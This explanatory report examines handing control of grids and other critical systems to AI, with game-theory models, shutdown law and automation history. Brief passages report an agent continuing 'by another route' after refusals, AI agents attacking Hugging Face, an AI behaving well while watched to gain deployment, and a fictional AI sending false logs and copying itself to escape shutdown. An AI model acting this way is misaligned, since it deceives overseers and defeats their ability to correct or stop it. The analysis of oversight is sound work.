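Reviewers seem to take more care over a few substantial decisions than over a stream of small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste, but they show that users read the plans.

Reviewing whole plans also helps because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action that is acceptable by itself can complete a sequence the user has forbidden. For example, a grid may be able to lose either of two power lines safely but not both. An engineer who approves the disconnections separately, an hour apart, could miss the danger that a single switching plan would reveal.

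The reviewer also needs enough time to find a mistake and stop it. An engineer can spend an afternoon on tomorrow's maintenance plan, but a Patriot missile crew may have seconds to question a computer's identification of an aircraft. If the utility wants 500 decisions made in a shift, it has to choose between hiring more reviewers and sending them only the most important decisions.

More time helps little if the reviewer spends it rereading the AI's own explanation. The engineer needs separate sensor readings, a simulator that doesn't rely on the AI, or a colleague in the field who can look at the equipment. Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Aghion and Tirole give a similar reason for getting involved early, noting that members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually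 have to accept it. Deciding first doesn't eliminate the problem, since the experts in the tumour study formed their own view first and still gave up a right answer in about 7% of assessments.

Finally, refusing a command must not be harder on the reviewer than approving it. An engineer who refuses a good command may have to explain a delay, while one who approves a bad command can say that the AI recommended it. A utility can change this by letting staff refuse without giving a reason and by never counting refusals against them. It also has to make sure that the AI can't get around a refusal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

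All these conditions can be hard to meet when restoring power after a large blackout. Sharma and Pursiainen, who would require human approval there, also warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload staff in an emergency, and that stress narrows people's attention just when they need to notice something unexpected. They therefore recommend substantial investment in simulations and exercises. Staff could also use those exercises to practise refusing bad recommendations.

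## Why might operators hand over control anyway, and could they take it back?

Operators may drop human approval deliberately, because the AI does the job better than the staff or because a rival has already dropped it. These pressures are strong in competitive industries and weaker for a regional grid operator, which has no rival. An operator can take control back fairly easily while its staff still know how to work without the AI. After ten years, removing the AI could cost so much that the operator would keep it despite a risk that would have stopped the operator from adopting it at the start.

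### Better performance earns more authority

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns to stop AI development before AI becomes too powerful to control. *Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay that gives its author's own views, argues that a dangerous AI would not have to take over power grids or financial systems, because people would already have put it in charge of them.

According to the essay, people give work to the best AI they can afford, so the AI that performs best on the widest range of tasks ends up with the most work. An AI capable of threatening humanity would be the most capable one available, so it would probably be running much of the economy before anyone agreed that it was dangerous. The essay's examples include AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Google's use of AI to save on data-centre cooling. Companies also already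 let AI models write and run code with little oversight because it is profitable.

Neither example is close to a critical system. Google's AI only gave advice in 2016, and a laboratory can check a predicted protein shape by experiment. Power plants don't fit the pattern so far, because engineers there leave the fastest safety decisions to simple relays that they can test, and the most general AI mostly does office work.

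AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the broader objection that people do not generally lose power by owning software far better than they are, even if it makes many decisions for them. Someone who follows a navigation app, for instance, still chooses the destination. But the driver finds out on arrival whether the app worked, while a grid operator might not discover for years that its AI had been saving money by accepting a slightly higher risk of a regional blackout.

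Better performance is therefore most likely to earn an AI more authority where people can check the results quickly. That includes a lot of routine work in critical systems, such as setting pump speeds.

### Rivals who drop approval

MIRI's essay also imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. One employs a team to work out why the AI recommends each trade, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes much more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

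In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same across the economy. They argue that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. Employers also have to follow rules on wages, safety and social security for human staff, while few comparable rules apply to AI.

Many critical systems have no such rivals, though. A household can't switch to a water company whose pumps respond faster, and its current company gains little from making a thousand extra pump decisions a day. Competition matters more for airlines, trading firms, and power plants that sell to the same grid.

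#### A game of two operators

Suppose two companies own competing power plants. Each uses an AI to decide how much electricity to produce, and a person approves every decision. The table gives one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, where *f* is the expected penalty for dropping human approval, such as a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
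|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approval | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops approval | 11 − *f* | 7 − *f* |

If only one company drops human approval, it saves on staff and reacts to prices faster, so it takes business from its rival. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and both pay for more accidents.

Without a penalty, each company earns more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if its rival keeps approval, and 7 instead of 4 if its rival drops it. Both therefore drop approval and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

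A penalty below 1 doesn't change this. If *f* is 0.5, both companies still drop approval and earn 6.5 each, so the penalty lowers their earnings without making anyone safer.

Between 1 and 3, each company wants to do whatever the other does. If *f* is 2, a company whose rival keeps approval earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If the rival has dropped it, the company earns 4 by keeping approval and 5 by dropping it. Either outcome can last, so expectations matter. A company that thinks its rival will keep approval with probability *q* should keep it too if

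*q* > (3 − *f*) / 2.

With a penalty of 1.2, the company will comply only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival is complying, but with a penalty of 2.8 it needs to be only more than 10% sure. When the penalty is between these values, a regulator could do a lot to encourage compliance by publishing reliable evidence that everyone is complying.

Above 3, keeping approval is always better. If *f* is 4, dropping it earns 7 instead of 10, or 3 instead of 4.

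In the game, approval is also easier to protect than to restore. If both companies have kept it, a penalty just above 1 stops either from dropping it alone. Once both have dropped it, the penalty has to exceed 3 before either will bring it back alone.

#### Which industries are like this?

Nobody has measured *f* for real industries, so any comparison is a judgement. In software development, *f* seems to be below 1. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it work without approval, and their companies are rarely penalised for it. The same may be true of battery and solar farms where they compete to sell electricity and no rule requires a person to approve each command. When other people bear the costs of accidents, that also keeps *f* low.

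Hospitals may be in the middle range. A hospital that let an AI read scans without a doctor would risk lawsuits. That risk would shrink once other hospitals had made the same change, because courts often judge a hospital by what its peers do.

Airliners and nuclear reactors seem to fall in the range above 3. A European airline cannot fly passengers on an aircraft with uncertified flight software, so it would lose its business if it dropped the required safeguards. An American reactor owner that let an unlicensed person or machine take over the controls could lose its permission to operate.

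The game does not apply to regional grid operators because they have no competitors. If they stop requiring approval, it will be for another reason, such as lower costs or faster decisions.

#### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that dropping human approval makes both companies worse off. If the AI were safer without human approval, both might earn 12 by dropping it, and there would be no reason to stop them.

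It also treats the choice as a single event, but companies that compete for years can hold each other to approval without any penalty. A company that drops approval gains 1 in the first year, but if its rival then drops it too, both earn 3 less than before in every later year. Dropping it then pays only if the company values next year's profit at less than a quarter of this year's. The threat of the rival following suit works only if the rival can see that approval has been dropped, and approval can become a formality without any visible change.

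### Attacks at machine speed

An attacker with AI may move faster than a utility's staff can approve countermeasures. The utility could respond by letting its own AI block commands or disconnect computers without staff approval.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos classed as frontier models, succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best American open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in about 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests, and the company benefits when utilities worry about attacks. The tests measured only planning, so they don't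 show whether a model could carry out an attack on a working plant, or how quickly.

July's attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because AI agents carried it out against live systems and OpenAI did not notice in time. OpenAI has since said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Having lost control of its agents, OpenAI therefore wants to give more authority to an AI, which would monitor the others and stop them without waiting for a person.

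Shutting down a misbehaving agent is a fairly safe action to automate, because the worst result is usually some lost work. Automating control of pumps and breakers is riskier. Sabin notes that unexpected commands can disturb industrial equipment, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service, and a mistaken defence could too. An attacker might not have to break into the controls if a few suspicious messages could make the utility's AI switch off the pumps.

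A utility can also respond quickly to an attack without giving a general-purpose model control of its equipment. A simple device can cut the connection between the office and the plant while the local controllers keep the water running. The threat of fast attacks is therefore a good reason to automate the defence of office networks and the links to a plant, but a much weaker reason to let an AI operate the plant.

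### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues focus on what happens after most companies have adopted AI. They argue that governments and companies serve people both because people can vote and choose what to buy and because these institutions need their work. A state, for example, needs taxpayers to fund it and police officers to enforce its laws, and the officers can refuse an order. If AI took over the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their influence as voters and consumers might weaken as well.

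States funded mainly by oil revenue are the closest existing example. They need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by AI profits to have similarly little reason to listen to the public.

The same could happen inside a utility. If 200 engineers run a power company's control rooms, its managers have to take notice when the engineers call a procedure unsafe and refuse to follow it. If an AI runs the control rooms instead, the managers can ignore the few engineers who remain, so the company would lose a safeguard just as it gave the AI more control.

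Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on government to protect people from such changes could just move the problem to government. If people lived on payments from a state that taxed AI companies, they would depend on the state more than the state depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that worsens the loss of influence and leaves out people who notice it and fight it. He argues that conflicts over AI could slow its spread, reverse it or send countries in different directions, as social conflict has done with earlier technologies.

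There are signs of such opposition. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of Americans said they would not want an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power station, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*. But people may object to noise and higher electricity bills without caring who operates the power grid. Opposition also doesn't always work. The FAA extended its SMART planning tool across the country a month after members of Congress asked it to stop.

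This opposition also comes while institutions still need people, so it cannot show what would happen once institutions no longer needed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models that later situation mathematically. In the model, institutions can protect the weaker side by imposing losses on the stronger side if there is conflict, but only while those losses are large compared with what the stronger side can produce. A law could still protect people after they had lost their leverage, but they would then depend on whoever enforced it.

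However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A town might be content to let an AI run its water supply as long as the water stayed clean and residents could replace the water company. They would still need a working replacement and some way to test the water.

Jedlička's objection is a convincing reason to doubt that the whole process will run smoothly to its end. It is less reassuring about any one utility, where the change could happen through retirements that nobody protests.

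### A good record

An AI that has worked well for years will seem to deserve more freedom, but its record is weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters than it feels.

Suppose half of the AI products sold to power plants are safe, with a 1-in-5,000 chance of a disaster each year, and the other half are risky, with a 1-in-100 chance. A plant buys one without knowing which kind it is. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the product is safe rises only from 50% to about 52%, because a risky product would also get through ten years more than 90% of the time. Most managers would surely feel more confident than that after a decade without trouble. Even a combined 100 disaster-free years at several plants using the same product would raise the chance to only about 73%.

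The record is even weaker evidence if the AI has a reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to trust it. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He may not be able to tell from interviews and trial periods which candidates will look after his interests and which only appear to. Richard Ngo, also quoted there, suggests that future AI systems might deceive people into deploying them widely and then use their positions to take power.

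Nobody has shown that an AI in a control room behaves this way, and a good record can justify less supervision of routine work such as setting pump speeds. But that record is little help in judging how the AI would handle a burst main during a drought, just as Waymo's record on city streets was little help in judging how its cars would drive on freeways.

### How the cost of removal grows

Handing over control would matter less if operators could easily take it back. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people never again have a realistic means of restoring their influence, so depending on AI or temporarily delegating decisions to it does not qualify. For a single operator, what matters most is how much money and effort it would take to regain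 control.

In an example from MIRI's essay, a hospital saves 100 lives a week, then 200 after it introduces AI. A manager who wants to remove the AI cannot call that a return to normal, because 100 more patients would die every week.

That example may understate the harm of removing the AI, because it assumes the hospital would go back to saving as many people as it did before. If the doctors have lost practice, as the Polish endoscopists may have, the hospital might save only 80 people a week without the AI. Removing it would then lead to 120 more deaths a week, including 20 people the hospital could have saved before it had any AI.

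The operator in the earlier model saved $20 million a year by giving an AI control, and could lose at most $5 billion in a disaster. In the table, the operator later considers removing the AI. The cost of rebuilding the fallback is spread over ten years and covers new staff, training and control software. The lost income comes from services that only the AI makes possible, such as connecting extra data centres to lines that run closer to their limits.

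| Yearly cost of removing the AI | At the start | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost savings | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Rebuilding the fallback | None | $5 million | $20 million |
| Lost income from new services | None | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| Yearly chance of disaster at which removal pays | 1 in 250 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 83 |

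Suppose engineers discover that the AI has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a disaster. If they had known this at the start, the company would have refused the AI. If they found out after three years, the company would still remove the AI. After ten years, it would keep the AI despite the same risk, because it would have become so dependent on the AI that removal would cost $60 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

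Human skills can start to decay before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A young engineer who thinks control rooms will soon need few people may train for something else, and the utility may then be unable to hire a new night shift at any reasonable price.

Operators can hand over control through a series of decisions that are each sensible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive, delegate more to AI, and then lose the ability to question the results. This is a hypothesis about future governments. If the same cycle began at a utility, the utility could break it fairly cheaply by paying some staff to keep practising the work themselves, though it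 might do so only if a regulator insisted.

### Could the authorities cut the power?

If an operator couldn't or wouldn't stop a dangerous AI, a government might try to cut off electricity to the data centre where it runs. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap News, 2026) explains that grid rules were not written for disconnecting an industrial site so urgently. Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

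Cutting the power is the last of six responses that Colgan and colleagues describe, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cut its network access and cancel its passwords voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
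| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and data-centre companies | One connection remains, or the legal power is untested |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI moves abroad |

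The paper illustrates this with a fictional company that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the company false logs. The model's developer cannot shut the AI down because the licence gives the developer no control over the company's version. The authorities know where the computers are but have no quick legal way to cut the power to them.

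Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous AI. They expect that officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Cutting the power is also unlikely to work against an AI that can move to other computers faster than anyone can issue an order. The legal gap therefore matters most for an AI that is dangerous but tied to hardware that people can find.

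#### Data centres that keep running

Even a lawful order might not stop the computers, because data centres have backup generators to keep them running if grid power is lost. *Flexing their intelligence* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that a power line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, in July 2026 made data centres switch to emergency power, which took more than 3 gigawatts of demand off the grid almost at once. The same month, the US Energy Department asked East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

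Some developers will need the grid even less. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its own sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. To cut off power to those sites, the authorities would also have to stop the turbines or their gas supply.

Utilities can arrange power cuts in advance. Under one contract, Georgia Power may reduce the supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 of its 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, SMARTmania reports. The cuts are meant for heatwaves and cold spells, and would leave more than two thirds of the supply on. But state regulators had to approve the contract, so they could ask for an emergency shutdown clause in later ones. That clause would also have to cover backup power.

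#### A legal off switch

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities shut down a rogue AI agent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lieu compares it to emergency stops in factories and the government's power to recall dangerous cars.

DW reports that the AI company would have to disable or slow down the processes an agent needs, rather than flip a physical switch. This could work well if the developer was running the AI, but not in the Brown paper's example, where the developer has no control over the copy. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it.

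A utility can disconnect an AI from the utility's own breakers without any of these powers, provided it has a switch and staff who can take over. The government's problem is harder if many utilities and hospitals rely on AI in the same data centre, because cutting the data centre's power would also stop the services they depend on.

MIRI's essay uses an episode from 1931 to argue that people would resist such a shutdown. After Thomas Edison died, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that the blackout would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and Americans instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for a minute. Because the blackout was only a tribute, the episode is weak evidence of what people would accept in an emergency. The essay is right that people would first have to agree that there was an emergency,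 but removing an AI from one plant requires much less agreement.

### AI that operators have withdrawn

The US Defense Department has carried out the largest well-documented removal of a general-purpose AI from important work. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains that the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

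The removal took longer than that. The Russian article *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026) reports that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in late August that more than 90% of the software was gone. He said the work was gradual because Claude was part of complex systems that had to keep running. The department confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that sources told the BBC staff were still using Claude for research and intelligence analysis the week before. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed how hard it can be to remove AI once an organisation has integrated it.

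The department signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI rather than go back to working without AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of leading models adapted for military use. This fits a remark in MIRI's essay that AI makes it easier to switch systems because it can do much of the conversion work. An operator may therefore be able to replace its AI fairly easily but still be unable to do without one.

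The case is also a poor test of whether an operator would give up a useful AI for safety reasons. The department removed Claude because its developer insisted on limits, and the department had far more money and political support for the change than a water company would have.

Other withdrawals have been much faster. Waymo suspended its freeway rides after California's order, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes. In both cases, people had another way to travel. Waymo's passengers could take slower streets or a car with a human driver, and airlines had other aircraft, although not always enough of them.

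These cases count against the claim that people never give up a useful technology once they depend on it. They are weaker evidence about an AI that runs a regional grid, because a city has no second grid to use while engineers repair the first. Few operators have given a general-purpose AI direct control of such a system, so there is hardly any experience of taking control back.

An operator can find out how dependent it has become by switching the AI off on an ordinary day, as Luo and colleagues did every second day in their cooling trials. A grid operator could start with one quiet night a month. If its staff found even that too risky, it would need to rebuild its fallback before giving the AI any more control.

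## What happened when aircraft, trains, cars and financial trading were automated?

The best evidence about how operators hand control to machines comes from the earlier automation of aircraft, trains, cars and stock markets. Machines gained authority in these fields over several decades, usually long after engineers first showed they could do the job. Serious accidents led to pauses and new safeguards, and shut down at least one company's robotaxi business, but they rarely ended the automation itself.

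The same five questions apply to each case: what people delegated, how long they waited after it became technically possible, what caused the delay, what an accident changed, and whether the machine had less authority afterwards.

### Aircraft

#### Automatic landing

In August 1937 a US Army Air Corps plane landed itself at Wright Field in Ohio with its crew on board. The first automatic landing with airline passengers came in June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident touched down at Heathrow. British regulators did not let Tridents carry passengers into very dense fog until the 1970s, although fog was the main reason to have the system.

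Much of the delay came from having to prove that automatic landing was safe. Regulators wanted no more than about one fatal accident per 10 million automatic landings. To meet that target, the Trident's designers fitted three sets of automatic controls, so that two could override one that failed. The target rate was far too low to measure in a trial, so they calculated the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Airports also had to install more precise radio beams.

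Pilots still land most flights by hand. Patrick Smith, an airline pilot who writes about flying, estimates that under 1% of landings are automatic. Airlines have little reason to automate more of them, because the pilots are on board anyway and need the practice.

In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when one of its altimeters wrongly showed that the plane had reached the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, cut it as if the plane were landing. The pilots noticed too late to prevent a crash that killed nine people. The Dutch Safety Board called for better altimeters and a better autothrottle, but no regulator withdrew automatic landing.

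#### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had failed. Boeing had added MCAS so that the plane would feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s, according to Fortune (2020).

MCAS required no technical breakthrough, and competition sped up its introduction. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes how pressure to keep up with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule. Airlines would also save money on training if the plane felt familiar to pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions.

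Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The airliner's version relied on one sensor, although the version on Boeing's military tanker compared two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation in about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

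The FAA had to approve the aircraft, but it had delegated some of that work to Boeing's employees. Delegation is practical because the engineers who designed a system know it better than any inspector, but it can also let the manufacturer effectively make decisions that are formally the regulator's. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

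Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, treats this as proof that the regulatory system itself was broken. That conclusion is hard to avoid, because prior approval is among the strongest barriers to giving a machine control, and here it let through software that could crash the plane after one sensor failed.

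Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, but it has less authority. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees.

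#### Flying with one pilot

Some airliners of the 1950s needed five people in the cockpit. Better radios, navigation equipment and engine controls replaced the radio operator, the navigator and finally the flight engineer. The American pilots' union fought that last change, but in 1981 a presidential task force decided that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without a flight engineer.

Manufacturers have since proposed going further by letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, possibly as a step towards flights with only one pilot, according to a study for EASA. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. EASA says one pilot may fly alone at night or on instruments only in a turboprop with nine or fewer passenger seats. The agency had already begun work on rules to allow the manufacturers' plan.

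AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that this work stalled in June 2025. After a study that used surveys, workshops and flight simulators, EASA concluded that there was not enough evidence that having one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two in today's cockpits. The pilot at the controls might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, or might need the toilet. The resting pilot might be too groggy to help in an emergency, and nobody would check the flying pilot's work.

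This is good evidence for the restriction view, because an industry with a clear financial interest wanted to remove a person and the regulator held it back before anyone had died. ECA, the European pilots' association, had asked for that kind of independent scrutiny and cited the 737 MAX as a warning about commercial pressure. ECA also has jobs to protect, but the EASA study's conclusion rested on technical grounds.

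Still, EASA did not rule out flying with one pilot. It wants new cockpit technology that can monitor the pilot's alertness and reduce the workload, and that has been shown to work on ordinary flights with two pilots. Most of the problems it lists are weaknesses of the remaining pilot, so better automation could solve them. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system from the American company Garmin that chooses an airport and lands the plane if the pilot collapses.

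### Trains

A train seems easier to automate than a plane, because it follows a track and can usually stop safely. London's Post Office ran driverless mail trains under the city from 1927. Driverless passenger trains came decades later, with an airport shuttle in Tampa in 1971 and urban lines in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and Lille, France, in 1983. The public transport association UITP counted about 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro lines in 2018.

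Trains on most main lines still have a driver in the cab. A main line may carry freight and passengers for several companies, past level crossings and signals of different ages, while a metro usually has one owner, one kind of train and no road crossings. Engineers can also design a new metro for driverless trains, whereas converting an old line means replacing equipment while people are using it. Paris had to fit platform doors at all 25 stations of its oldest metro line before the line became fully driverless in 2012.

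#### The cost of conversion

Removing a train's driver also saves little per passenger. A driver who costs $40 an hour adds eight cents an hour per passenger on a train with 500 people, but the full $40 in a taxi with one. This helps explain why investors have put billions into driverless cars while many railways have kept their drivers. A leaked Transport for London analysis reportedly put the cost of driverless trains across the Underground at about £7 billion.

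The mining company Rio Tinto found it worthwhile to convert a railway to driverless trains, which carry iron ore across a network of about 1,700 kilometres in Western Australia. The network is private, remote and used by one company, so Rio Tinto received most of the benefit. Even so, the project cost about $940 million and finished several years late.

#### What unions changed

Rail unions have delayed driverless trains and affected how companies introduce them. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically since 1968, yet a member of staff still sits in the cab, closes the doors and starts the train. When the Paris metro company converted a line to driverless trains, it moved the drivers to other work instead of dismissing them.

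Strikes, a union's main source of leverage, can also make automation more attractive. During the French strikes of December 2019, the two driverless metro lines in Paris kept running while most of the others closed or ran a reduced service. A manager deciding whether to automate another line would surely have noticed. Similarly, if power station staff threatened to strike over AI, they would give the company another reason to want it.

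#### When automatic trains crashed

In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off backwards and hit the end of the track, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. Trains ran with drivers for almost three months while the operator fixed the design. Driverless service then resumed.

Washington's metro took far longer to restore automatic driving. In June 2009 an automatically driven train hit a stopped train that the detection equipment had failed to register, killing nine people. The metro switched to manual driving, and no line returned to automatic operation until December 2024. Fifteen years of manual driving on a busy urban railway is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators never take control back. The switch was fairly cheap because the metro had kept drivers on its trains.

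Accidents can also lead to more automation if a person caused them. In September 2008 a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal while its driver was sending text messages, and 25 people died in the collision. A month later Congress ordered railways to install systems that stop a train when its driver fails to. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it, and the railways finished in December 2020.

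### Cars

In 1995 a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while its passengers worked the pedals. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Developers spent most of those 25 years on rare and awkward situations, because a car has to deal with pedestrians, police officers and roadworks, which a metro train never does.

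#### Uber in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator was supposed to be watching. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away at that point, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres.

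Uber had designed the system to leave braking to the operator once a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency brakes and collision warning. The operator was looking at her phone, a typical result of complacency about automation. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports, and the unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

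Uber had therefore weakened two fallbacks while its software was still unreliable. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A court later put the operator on probation, while prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. If other companies can expect blame to be divided the same way, putting a person in the driver's seat protects them from some of the consequences of bad automation.

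Arizona suspended Uber's tests but let other companies, including Waymo, continue. Uber returned to the road in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency brakes available again. It told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a company that develops driverless trucks.

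The crash had less effect on national rules. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, require companies that test such cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, which helps regulators after a crash but does not require companies to show beforehand that a test is safe.

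#### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to operate without drivers in California after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but ran over her. The robotaxi stopped, then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

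The second movement was a fallback. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but it made this one worse because the software did not detect where the woman was. A fallback for a power plant could do similar harm if its designers had planned for a different emergency.

In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged Cruise's self-driving cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when one of its cars first stopped, and had not mentioned that the car moved again. The department learned about the second movement from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired later blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

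The suspension took effect immediately and had no fixed end, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could apply to return once it had corrected the problems. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and it never revived its robotaxi business. General Motors stopped funding that business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and cited the cost of expanding in an increasingly competitive market.

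#### Waymo to 2026

Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In Los Angeles County, crashes involving its cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company reports fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. Most of the crashes were minor, and fewer than 1% of those reported in the county in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

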